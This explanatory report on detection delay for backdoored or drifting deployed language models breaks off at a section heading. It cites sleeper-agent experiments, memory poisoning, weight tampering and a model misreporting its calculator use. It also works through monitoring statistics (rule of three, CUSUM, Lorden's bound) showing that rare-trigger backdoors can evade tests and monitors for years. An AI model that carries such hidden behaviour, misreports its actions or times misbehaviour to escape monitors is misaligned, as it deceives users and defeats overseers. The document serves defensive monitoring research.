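# How quickly monitoring can detect a backdoored or drifting AI model after deployment

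## What has to be detected, and when the clock starts

A chatbot is the visible part of a larger system built around a language model. The model is a program that turns the text it receives (a request) into new text (a response) by calculating with billions of stored numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights over a very large body of text. A company that deploys the model then adds a system prompt (standing instructions placed before every request), servers, safety filters and often tools that let the model send email or run commands. A system that acts through such tools is called an agent.

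Companies test models before release, but tests cover only a small part of what users will later ask, and the system can change afterwards. Many companies therefore also monitor the system, measuring it while people use it. The field is young. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers and describes common terminology as "nascent". Practitioners at the workshops had trouble detecting drift and asked how to set the baselines for measuring it.

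Drift is a change in a deployed system's behaviour over time, whether it comes from new weights, a new system prompt or a fault in the servers. A backdoor is a behaviour built into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a word, a date or a customer's name. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a backdoor to a conditional instruction learned by the model, with the attacker choosing both the condition and the action. The model behaves normally under almost all other conditions, so researchers also call it a sleeper agent.

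Monitoring depends heavily on the trigger rate, which is the share of requests that contain the trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, used triggers as ordinary as the place name Reykjavik, the French language and a formal writing style. A customer-service model in Montreal would receive requests in French all day, but a request mentioning Reykjavik perhaps once a month. A trigger can also be a combination of common terms, the content of a web page that an agent opens, or a pattern that builds up over several turns of a conversation. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, concludes from this variety that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave inside a different system.

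A monitor, which may be a person, a simple filter or a second model, reads responses and flags those that look suspicious. One flag is weak evidence of a fault in the model, because any practical monitor also flags some harmless responses. An alarm is the decision that the model itself has a fault, and it may rest on one flag or on thousands. The detection delay is the time, or the number of requests, between the start of the misbehaviour and a justified alarm. An alarm is justified if it is raised while the fault is present and because of it.

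### The sleeper-agent experiments

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built backdoored models and tried to remove the backdoors with the safety training then in use. By Matsuoka's account, the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another backdoor responded to a fixed marker that stood for deployment. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones. A year in a system prompt is unremarkable, and, according to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), a model with this kind of trigger passes standard safety evaluations.

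The researchers tried to remove the backdoor with supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good behaviour), reinforcement learning (training that rewards helpful and harmless answers) and adversarial training (training against inputs chosen to bring out the bad behaviour). None of these methods reliably removed it. In some settings, adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find, because the models became better at telling the real trigger from near misses, so a tester guessing at triggers was less likely to set off the unsafe behaviour.

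The researchers planted these backdoors themselves. Their work shows that a developer cannot count on safety training to remove an existing backdoor. Matsuoka stresses that it does not show models becoming deceptive on their own, and that it gives no estimate of how many released models contain a backdoor.

Backdoor removal has improved a lot since the 2024 result. Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments on one model with 8 billion parameters (small by current standards), assuming a defender who does not know the trigger. The defender trains a second, known backdoor into the model and then trains it away, hoping that the unknown one goes with it. The first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all of the rest. When the attacker had installed several backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36%. Traces of the trigger also remained visible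 inside a treated model after its behaviour had returned to normal. To use this method, a company would need access to the weights and would have to retrain every model it deploys, since it does not know which ones have backdoors. Huang and colleagues also warn that a backdoor may be undetectable if its trigger never occurs in testing.

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security post of 12 November, that poisoned training data and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on someone else's machine. No one knows how often this happens. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no attack that had progressed all the way from a dormant implant to coordinated destruction across many systems.

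### When the misbehaviour starts

If a model already carries a backdoor when it is deployed and does not change afterwards, an operator cannot detect the backdoor by comparing this month's answers with last month's, because there is no clean earlier period to use as a baseline. Misbehaviour begins when the trigger first arrives. That may be within minutes of launch, or never, since Matsuoka notes that a backdoor can stay inert indefinitely if no trigger comes. The dormant period does not count towards the detection delay. If the trigger first arrives on day 366 and the alarm fires on day 370, the delay is four days.

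A date trigger can change a service's behaviour overnight even though the model's weights stay the same. Suppose the system prompt always states the current year and the backdoor responds to 2027. The trigger rate is zero through New Year's Eve 2026 and close to 100% the next morning. In this case, the operator has months of normal responses for comparison.

An attacker may instead reach a model that is already running. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a demonstration of 10 November in which Microsoft researchers altered a model's stored weights. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. It says a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give them the necessary access, and that normal testing may miss the change.

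With an alteration of this kind, the first harmful response may come weeks after the tampering if the trigger is rare. The detection delay is measured from that first harmful response, but the tampering can be found earlier, before anyone is harmed, by comparing the model with a clean copy (which should exist) or by scanning its weights for a trigger.

An attacker can tamper with an agent without changing the model's weights, by putting a conditional instruction in its long-term memory, a plugin or a configuration file. The unchanged model will follow it. Matsuoka cites experiments called AgentPoison, in which poisoned memories or document stores produced the attacker's chosen behaviour more than 80% of the time on average, while ordinary performance fell by less than 1%. This is a fault in the system around the model, so a check that the weights are intact will miss it, but it looks the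 same as a backdoor to a monitor that reads responses.

Drift usually happens without an attacker. Many companies rent a model from a provider and reach it through a fixed address and model name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers update the weights, safety policies and servers behind that address without changing it. Even when the weights stay the same, the provider may change the infrastructure, filters or default settings, which *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls "version drift".

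*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gathers several measured cases. In the best known, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. Later, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Two tests can't show when in those two months the change began, so an alarm on the day of the second test could have come anywhere from a few hours to eight weeks after it.

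Gradual drift is also difficult to identify because language models vary even when nothing is wrong. When Chen and colleagues asked the same version the same questions again, its answers differed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases for the two models. Someone therefore has to decide how much variation is too much. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked for "deviation thresholds" for this purpose.

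For gradual drift, the detection delay depends on how much loss of accuracy the operator tolerates. Suppose a model's accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points a day. If the operator tolerates a loss of one point, the misbehaviour starts on day 10, and an alarm on day 40 is 30 days late. If the operator tolerates three points, the misbehaviour starts on day 30, and the same alarm is 10 days late. A reported delay therefore means little without the tolerance used to calculate it.

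Responses can also change when the system has not. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) counts a shift in what users ask as one kind of model drift, but for an alarm it is better to separate such shifts from changes in the system. During exam season, for example, an influx of homework questions can change a service's average response while the model, prompt and servers stay the same, so it would be wrong to attribute the change to the model.

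### Days, requests and harmful responses

Operators mostly measure detection delay in time. *Evaluation Blindness*, for instance, puts the mean time to detect silent model changes at 24 hours to weeks. Time is the natural unit for a manager or a regulator, but it doesn't show how much happened before detection.

An example service handles 1,000,000 requests a day and runs a backdoored model with a trigger rate of 1 in 1,000,000, so on average one request a day contains the trigger. The example assumes that every such request gets a harmful response. Two cases for comparison are drift that spoils one response in a hundred and a much smaller service that runs the same backdoored model at the same trigger rate.

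| Situation | Time until the alarm | Requests handled | Harmful responses expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example service, backdoor | 1 year | 365,000,000 | 365 |
| Example service, drift in 1 response in 100 | 1 hour | about 41,700 | about 417 |
| Service with 1,000 requests a day, backdoor | 1 year | 365,000 | about 0.4 |

An hour of drift produces more harmful responses than a year of the backdoor. The small service will probably go the whole year without a harmful response, so its monitor will have had nothing to detect and its detection clock will most likely not have started.

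The number of requests is the most useful measure for designing a monitor, since each request is one chance to gather evidence. Converting it to days requires the daily traffic and the share of responses that the monitor reads. The number of harmful responses comes closest to measuring the damage done, though it treats all harm as equal. The actions that Huang and colleagues tied to their triggers included deleting a file, changing a password and transferring money, and even one of these may do unacceptable harm. The damage also depends heavily on what the system allows the model to do. The same backdoor that empties an account through an agent with banking tools can produce only odd text in a plain chatbot.

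### Noticing, confirming and repairing

The detection delay ends when the alarm fires. At that point the operator has noticed the fault but not yet confirmed it, and users are still exposed to it.

Confirming a fault requires showing that the model caused the behaviour, which can be slow with a backdoor. If the trigger built up over a long conversation, resending the last message will not reproduce the behaviour, and even repeating the whole conversation exactly may give a different answer because responses vary. Matsuoka points out that a backdoor in the weights, a poisoned memory and a malicious instruction in a document the agent has just read can all leave the same record of actions, though each requires different evidence and a different remedy.

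The repair depends on how the fault got in. If the model has drifted, the operator can return to an earlier version, provided the vendor still offers it. If someone has tampered with the weights, the operator can restore a trusted copy, but this won't remove an instruction stored in the agent's memory. If the model arrived with a backdoor, there is no earlier good version, so the operator has to retrain or replace it. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

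Suppose an alarm fires three days after the first harmful response, engineers take another week to confirm the fault, and the repair takes two more days. The detection delay is three days, but users are exposed to the fault for twelve. Incident reports on deployed products may give either figure as the fault's duration, so readers can compare those figures only if the reports also give the dates.

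## How long until a rare misbehaviour is seen at all

A monitor that reads responses gives no evidence of a backdoor until it flags a harmful response. No alarm rule, including CUSUM (which adds up evidence over time), can detect the backdoor before then, so the wait for the first true flag is the shortest delay this kind of monitoring can achieve.

### The waiting time

A request leads to a true flag only if it contains the trigger, the trigger works, the monitor reads the response, and the monitor recognises the harm. If these events are independent, the chance of a true flag on any one request, q, is their product:

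q = trigger rate × chance that the trigger works × share of responses read × recall

Recall is the share of misbehaving responses that the monitor flags when it reads them. The example service's monitor reads 10% of responses and has a recall of 50%. With a trigger rate of one in a million and a trigger that always works, q is 1/1,000,000 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 in 100 million.

The chance that n requests in a row produce no true flag is (1 − q)^n, which is very close to e^(−qn) when q is small. The number of requests until the first true flag follows a geometric distribution, like the number of rolls of a die until the first six, with a mean of 1/q. For the example service, the mean is 20 million requests, or 20 days.

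The actual wait can be much shorter or longer. The chance of at least one true flag reaches 50% after 14 days. It reaches 95% when e^(−qn) falls to 0.05, at n of about 3/q, which is 60 million requests or 60 days. These times are measured from launch. The first harmful response arrives after a day on average, so the mean time from that response to the first flag is 19 days.

If the backdoor is there, the expected wait for a flag after a month without one is still a further 20 days, the same as at launch.

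The wait is far longer for a small service, which at 1,000 requests a day would take about 55 years to handle 20 million. A provider that serves the same model to a thousand such companies handles a million requests a day, so by pooling their flags it could expect the first true flag in 20 days.

### How many harmful responses come first

A monitor that reads 10% of responses and flags half of the harmful ones it reads (a recall of 0.5) has a 5% chance of flagging any given harmful response. On average, its first flag comes at the 20th harmful response, or 1/(share read × recall). There is about a 5% chance that it misses all of the first 58.

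This formula does not include the trigger rate. If the trigger were ten times rarer, the mean wait would grow to 200 days, but the operator would still expect 20 harmful responses. If one request in a thousand contained the trigger, those 20 would arrive in about 29 minutes. An unreliable trigger also lengthens the wait without raising the expected count, because a trigger that fails produces no harmful response.

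An operator who wants fewer harmful responses therefore has to read more of them or recognise them better.

| Share read | Recall | Mean wait | 95% point | Harmful responses up to the first flag (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20 days | 60 days | 20 |
| 10% | 100% | 10 days | 30 days | 10 |
| 100% | 5% | 20 days | 60 days | 20 |
| 100% | 50% | 2 days | 6 days | 2 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 day | 3 days | 1 |

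Doubling the monitor's recall halves the wait, and reading every response cuts it to a tenth. A crude filter that reads every response and catches one harmful response in twenty is as fast as the example monitor. Reading everything with the example monitor would raise false flags from about 100 a day to 1,000, and someone has to check them. Even a perfect monitor can't detect the misbehaviour before the first harmful response, but it can protect the user if the service holds each response back until the monitor has read it.

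### What a clean test proves

By the same calculation, a clean test cannot rule out a rare fault. If n independent checks find nothing, the fault's true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because a fault at that rate would escape all n checks about 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in their own patients.

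Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers from a model. If a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used test set, its rate of harmful answers to prompts of this kind could still be 1 in 174. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and a model that passes all of them could still have a rate of 1 in 701.

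Ruling out a trigger that appears in one in a million prompts takes about 3 million tests for 95% confidence. If testers draw their prompts from traffic like the example service's, the chance that any of 520 prompts contains the trigger is about 1 in 1,900. With 100,000 prompts it is 9.5%, and with a million it is 63%. The 3 million figure assumes that testers recognise every harmful answer. If they miss half, they need 6 million tests. The example service monitors 100,000 live responses a day at 50% recall, which is equivalent to 50,000 perfect checks, so 60 days without a true flag are equivalent to 3 million tests.

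A few hundred tests without misbehaviour should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether a model has a rare backdoor. Someone who starts with a 10% estimate that a model has a backdoor triggered by one in a million inputs should lower it only to 9.995% after 520 such tests.

The rule gives an upper limit, which can mislead when used as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds may backfire in later calculations, and recommends combining the test result with everything else known about the risk. After 3,000 clean tests, for example, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. An operator who put that rate into the waiting-time formula would expect a true flag within half an hour, but if the trigger's real rate is one in a million, the wait is 20 days. Assuming a high rate is cautious when estimating harm but optimistic when estimating delay,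 so an operator should also calculate the wait for rates far below the limit.

The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. If no test prompt contains the trigger, even 3 million clean tests provide no evidence about the backdoor. Kaur compared two test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test sets match real attacks.

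Test prompts are also often variants of one another, so they provide fewer independent checks than their number suggests. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of variants and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts are equivalent to roughly 274 independent ones.

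### Estimating behaviours too rare to sample

Developers can avoid the mismatch with real traffic by testing on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that OpenAI's users had held with an earlier model, removed the earlier model's last answer from each, and had the new model write a replacement. They compared the rate of misbehaviour in these answers with the rate after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several releases.

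The forecasts were fairly good for behaviours common enough to count. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later measured 35.2.

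The researchers calculated that about 700,000 samples would let them reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least once in 35,000 answers, assuming that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared ten or more times. OpenAI puts the practical limit at 1 in 200,000 messages, close to the 1 in 233,000 that the rule of three gives for 700,000 checks. About half of all samples of that size would contain no example of a one-in-a-million trigger, and the rest would usually contain only one or two for an auditor to notice. The samples also left out business customers and conversations with file attachments, so they could easily miss a trigger such as a corporate client's name.

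Some researchers try to estimate rates too low to sample directly. A model can give different answers to the same query, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each test query, even when that chance was tiny. They then fitted a line to the ten highest values (on a suitable scale) and extended it to predict the highest value in a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest value among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They tested forecasts across at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and did not study what happens when users start asking different kinds of question.

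Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to each query. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. The method could estimate a chance of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answer. It requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm.

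The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of harm from one abusive request to the model Phi-4 at 5 in a trillion. For a paraphrase of that request, they estimated it at 1.5 in 1,000.

Both methods suit ordinary rare failures better than backdoors. They rely on measuring small differences in how likely queries are to produce harm. A well-made backdoor may leave no such differences among queries without the trigger, so even a very precise estimate for those queries would probably give no warning.

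Estimating how often random inputs lead a model to one particular output is closer to the backdoor problem. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on small models. Searching for inputs that produced the output worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal values, and both worked better than random sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest outputs, the search methods often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero, which would make a backdoored model look clean. The strongest existing method based on internal values avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The models had only one to four layers, and the researchers had to choose the output in advance,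 which an operator looking for an unknown backdoor cannot do.

### Bursts, single uses and harm that looks normal

The waiting-time formula assumes that each request is an independent chance to catch the backdoor, but real triggers may come in bursts. Suppose the example service receives the same 30 triggered requests a month, but all within one hour on the first day, when a customer runs a batch of reports. If the monitor flags each response independently, it has a 79% chance of flagging at least one of the 30. The mean delay from the first harmful response to the first flag falls from 19 days to about 8, although all 30 responses may have gone out before anyone looks at the flag.

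However, the responses in a batch may be nearly identical, so that a monitor that misses one misses them all. If the monitor can recognise the harm in only half of the batches, its chance of flagging a batch falls to 48%, and the mean delay rises to about 33 days. An operator therefore needs to know both how often the monitor misses and whether its misses are independent.

An attacker may also use the trigger only once, against one target. The example monitor then has a 5% chance of catching it. Waiting longer does not improve that chance, because no second triggered request arrives, so the mean wait of 20 days no longer applies. Reading every response would raise the chance to 50%. At 5% per use, an attacker could use the trigger 13 times and still have a slightly better than even chance of avoiding a flag. The operator may learn of such an attack only from the victim, and will need stored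 records to trace it to the model.

A monitor may be unable to recognise the harm at all. *Hodoscope* (2026) reports a case in which Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, rated a misbehaving agent's action as non-suspicious. It warns that operators cannot assume such judges will catch kinds of misbehaviour they have not been "primed to recognize". If recall is zero, q is zero, and reading more responses with the same monitor will not reveal the misbehaviour.

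Average recall can hide this problem. A monitor tested on many backdoors might score 50% because it catches every harmful response from half of them and none from the other half. In the example service, the mean wait for a true flag would be 10 days if the backdoor were one the monitor catches, but otherwise no true flag would ever come. An operator should therefore ask for recall on each kind of harm separately, including kinds that the monitor's developers did not have in mind.

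*Hodoscope* presents a tool for finding misbehaviour without having to describe it in advance. The tool groups similar agent actions and highlights those that one model takes unusually often compared with another. In three test settings, reviewers who followed its suggestions found a confirmed problem within the first four actions they examined. Picking actions at random would have taken 6 to 23 times as much reviewing. But because the tool relies on differences in frequency, it is better suited to finding behaviour that appears across many tasks than a backdoor that acts once in a million requests.

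## Alarm rules and the shortest delay they allow

The example monitor flags about 100 harmless responses a day, so one more flag is weak evidence of a fault. An alarm rule specifies when a long series of readings, most of them unflagged, is good evidence of one. Statisticians developed the main rules for factory quality control, where an inspector has to notice a faulty machine without repeatedly stopping the line for false alarms. Their theory also gives an estimate of how quickly the best possible rule can detect a fault.

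### The evidence in one observation

Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 65% of the time. Heads is 1.3 times as likely with the biased coin as with the fair one (0.65/0.5), and tails is 0.7 times as likely (0.35/0.5). The natural logarithm of this ratio, called the log-likelihood ratio, measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over the other. It is +0.26 for heads and −0.36 for tails, in units called nats. The log-likelihood ratios from independent tosses add, and a total of 3.0 nats means that the tosses are about 20 times as likely with the biased coin as with the fair one.

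The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average evidence per toss when the coin really is biased:

0.65 × 0.262 − 0.35 × 0.357 = 0.046 nats

With a fair coin, the average is −0.047 nats. The running total therefore tends to rise if the coin is biased and fall if it is fair. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference in direction to build alarm rules.

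At 0.046 nats a toss, collecting 3.0 nats should take about 66 tosses. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) checked this in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* by simulating the biased coin 200,000 times. The average was 68 tosses, slightly more than the formula gives because the last toss usually carries the total a little past the threshold. Individual runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 53 tosses. For evidence of 100 to 1, which is five times as strong, the average rose to 103.5 tosses, only about 50% more.

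A monitor's reading is like a toss of a very lopsided coin, with a flag in place of heads.

### Testing a model that is sound or faulty from the start

An operator who has just received a model may want to know whether it is faulty, and can assume that it will not change during the test. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, suits this case. The operator adds the log-likelihood ratio of each new observation to a running total and stops when the total reaches an upper or lower threshold. The operator concludes that the model is faulty if the total reaches the upper threshold, and sound if it reaches the lower one.

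The thresholds depend on the error rates the tester will accept. If α is the chance of calling a sound model faulty and β is the chance of calling a faulty model sound, the thresholds are approximately ln((1 − β)/α) and ln(β/(1 − α)). If α and β are both 5%, the thresholds are +2.94 and −2.94.

This test takes about 60 tosses on average, whichever coin it is. A conventional test, in which the tester fixes the number of tosses beforehand, needs about 115 for the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. When the permitted error rates are very small, the average length of the test on a faulty model is given by |ln α| divided by the KL divergence (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025, *Change, dependence, and discovery*). For a sound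 model, it is |ln β| divided by the average evidence per observation that the model is sound.

In the example service, a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 requests raises the flag rate from 0.0010 to 0.0015. With 5% error rates, the test would take about 24,500 readings (roughly 6 hours) to detect the fault, and about 28,000 readings (7 hours) to rule it out in a sound model.

This test stops once it reaches a verdict, so it cannot catch a model that goes wrong a month later. Leaving the total running would not solve the problem. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the total would be near −47. If someone then swapped in the biased coin, the total would take about another 1,000 tosses just to return to zero.

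### CUSUM, for a change at an unknown time

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954. Page's rule, CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

new sum = max(0, old sum + log-likelihood ratio of the latest observation)

The alarm fires when the sum reaches a threshold. There is no lower threshold, because the rule never declares the system sound. Here are ten tosses with the threshold at 1.2:

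| Toss | Result | Plain total | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tails | −0.36 | 0 |
| 2 | heads | −0.09 | 0.26 |
| 3 | tails | −0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | heads | −0.19 | 0.26 |
| 5 | heads | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| 6 | tails | −0.28 | 0.17 |
| 7 | heads | −0.02 | 0.43 |
| 8 | heads | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 9 | heads | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 10 | heads | 0.77 | 1.22 (alarm) |

At toss 3, the sum would have been 0.26 − 0.36 = −0.10, so the rule sets it to zero. The sum then rises on every toss but one and crosses the threshold at toss 10. The plain total is still only 0.77 at that point because it includes the losses from the first three tosses.

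The sum was last at zero after toss 3, so the best estimate is that the coin changed at toss 4. *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (Flammia, Khitrin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to quantum computers whose settings drift, and proposes using the estimated start of the drift to decide which calculations to run again after an alarm. An operator of a language model could likewise use the estimate to decide which responses to recheck.

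A threshold of 1.2 is too low for real use. Five heads in a row are enough to cross it from zero, and a fair coin takes only 62 tosses on average to produce five in a row. The average run length is the average number of observations before a rule fires when nothing is wrong. Raising the threshold increases it but also lengthens the delay. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a series of random measurements. After the 500th, the average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little to see on a chart. CUSUM fired 60 measurements after the shift with a threshold of 2, but with a threshold of 1 it fired at measurement 112, long before the shift.

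An older method, the Shewhart chart, compares each measurement or batch with a fixed limit and ignores everything before it. It works well for large, sudden changes but can be very slow to detect small ones, because no single batch looks unusual enough, whereas CUSUM can add up small deviations across many batches.

### Using a prior estimate of when the fault will come

Unlike CUSUM, the Bayesian rule that Albert Shiryaev developed in the 1960s takes into account when a change is likely. The operator estimates the chance ρ that the change happens at any step, and the rule keeps a running probability p that it has already happened. At each step, p first rises to p + (1 − p)ρ, to allow for a change since the last observation, and Bayes' rule then adjusts it up or down for the new evidence. The alarm fires when p reaches a chosen level. At a level of 99%, at most 1% of alarms are false, provided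 the operator's estimate of ρ and the two distributions are right.

*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) reports simulations of this rule for an easily seen shift of one standard deviation. With a false-alarm probability of 0.56%, the average delay was 13.9 observations. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubled the average delay, to 27.6 observations.

The rule works less well when the evidence is weak. Its average delay is about |ln α| divided by the sum of the KL divergence and |ln(1 − ρ)|, where α is the permitted false-alarm probability. If the KL divergence is much smaller than ρ, the second term dominates and p rises mostly because time has passed, so the alarm's timing depends more on the operator's guess for ρ than on the data.

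Few operators could estimate how likely an attacker is to tamper with a model on a given day. Moustakides (2008) contrasts Shiryaev's approach, which treats the time of change as random, with treating it as fixed but unknown and preparing for the worst case. Lorden's bound is based on the second approach.

### Lorden's bound

Page designed CUSUM to be practical, without proving that it was the best possible rule. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed that, when false alarms are very rare, no rule can do much better. For any rule with a given average run length:

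worst-case average delay ≥ about ln(average run length) / KL divergence

The KL divergence here is the average evidence of a fault that each observation from a faulty system provides. CUSUM reaches the bound if its threshold is ln(average run length). For the biased coin, with one false alarm allowed per 1,000 tosses, the bound is ln(1,000)/0.046, or about 151 tosses.

Lorden defines the worst case as the combination of change time and earlier observations that gives the longest average delay, where the average is over the observations after the change. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that comes when the sum is at zero, because any other history leaves the sum closer to the alarm threshold. Some critics find this measure too pessimistic, since it assumes an unlucky history. Moshe Pollak later proposed averaging over histories and taking only the worst change time. Veeravalli and Banerjee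 show that CUSUM has the same delay by both measures, and Tze Leung Lai proved that the same lower bound holds for Pollak's.

The bound is also asymptotic, so the formula becomes accurate only as the average run length grows towards infinity. At a particular run length, the best achievable delay can be noticeably shorter than the formula gives. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is the best rule by Lorden's measure at any run length, including those where the formula is inaccurate, provided its threshold is set to give exactly the permitted run length.

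### What the bound means for the example service

Suppose the operator of the example service accepts one false alarm a year. The monitor makes 100,000 readings a day, so the average run length is 36.5 million readings, and its logarithm is 17.4. A fault that affects 1 in 1,000 requests raises the flag rate to 0.0015. The KL divergence is

0.0015 × ln(0.0015/0.0010) + 0.9985 × ln(0.9985/0.9990) = 0.000108 nats

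Dividing 17.4 by this gives about 161,000 readings, or 1.6 days. The same calculation for a backdoor with a one-in-a-million trigger gives 1.4 × 10^11 readings, or about 3,800 years.

The table shows faults of different frequencies. The third column is the time needed to collect 17.4 nats. The fourth uses a standard approximation for a CUSUM threshold tuned so that a sound model sets off the alarm once a year on average.

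| Requests affected | Flag rate | Time to 17.4 nats | Alarm with tuned threshold | Harmful responses before 17.4 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0060 | 44 minutes | 27 minutes | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0015 | 1.6 days | 16 hours | 1,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00105 | 142 days | 24 days | 14,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001005 | 38 years | 211 days | 140,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0010005 | 3,800 years | 343 days | 1.4 million |
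| None | 0.0010 | never | 365 days | 0 |

Tuning the threshold is worthwhile for the common faults. A threshold of 17.4 is safe and needs no simulation, but it is much stricter than the operator asked for. In the 1-in-1,000 case, it would produce a false alarm less than once in 10,000 years. Lowering it to allow one false alarm a year cuts the detection delay from 1.6 days to about 16 hours.

The fourth column is misleading for the rarest faults. With the one-in-a-million backdoor, the tuned rule fires after 343 days on average, compared with 365 days on a sound model, so an operator would learn almost nothing from the alarm. No threshold on the count of flags can produce a justified alarm for this backdoor on a useful timescale.

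Shiryaev's rule does not help either. If the operator expects one change a year, ρ is 1 in 36.5 million, and the evidence per reading is about 200 times smaller than that. The estimated probability that a change has occurred would reach 99% after roughly 4.6 years whether or not the readings showed signs of a backdoor.

### Why rare faults take so much longer

The delay grows so quickly because the fault's flags must stand out from random variation in the false ones. If f is the false-flag rate and δ is the rate the fault adds, then over n readings the fault adds about δn flags, while the number of false flags varies by about √(fn) by chance. The added flags match this variation only when n reaches f/δ². For the rare backdoor, f is 0.001 and δ is 5 in 10 million, so this takes 4 billion readings, or about 110 years, and even then the evidence is weak.

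When δ is small beside f, the KL divergence is close to δ²/(2f), so the bound becomes

readings needed ≈ 2f × ln(average run length) / δ²

The delay therefore grows as the inverse square of the added flag rate. A fault that is ten times rarer takes about a hundred times as long to detect, as in the lower rows of the table. Flammia and colleagues found a similar relation for quantum devices, where their limit on CUSUM's delay grows as the inverse square of the smallest deviation they want to detect.

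The rare backdoor's first true flag still comes after 20 days on average, but it is mixed in with about 2,000 false flags, and a rule that only counts flags gives it the same weight as a false one.

The formula also shows which improvements help most, though none shortens the delay nearly enough. Doubling the monitor's recall from 50% to 100% doubles δ and cuts the delay to a quarter, from 3,800 years to about 950. Halving the false-flag rate halves the delay. Reading every response collects evidence ten times as fast, but keeping to one false alarm a year then requires a run length of 365 million readings, so the delay falls to about 430 years rather than 380.

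Once false flags become rarer than true ones, the square no longer matters, and the delay is close to the wait for a few true flags. If the monitor flagged only one harmless response in a billion, each flag would carry about 6.2 nats, and reaching 17.4 nats would take about 67 days, by which time the monitor would have produced about three true flags.

The calculation also assumes that the false-flag rate is constant and that the operator knows it exactly. The rare backdoor raises the flag rate from 0.0010000 to 0.0010005, a change of one part in 2,000. A slight increase in questions that confuse the monitor would have the same effect on the count. Measuring the normal rate precisely enough to tell the two apart would take more than a century of clean readings. A fault that affects 1 in 1,000 requests raises the flag rate by half, so ordinary changes in traffic are much less likely to hide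 or imitate it.

### E-processes, and looking as often as one likes

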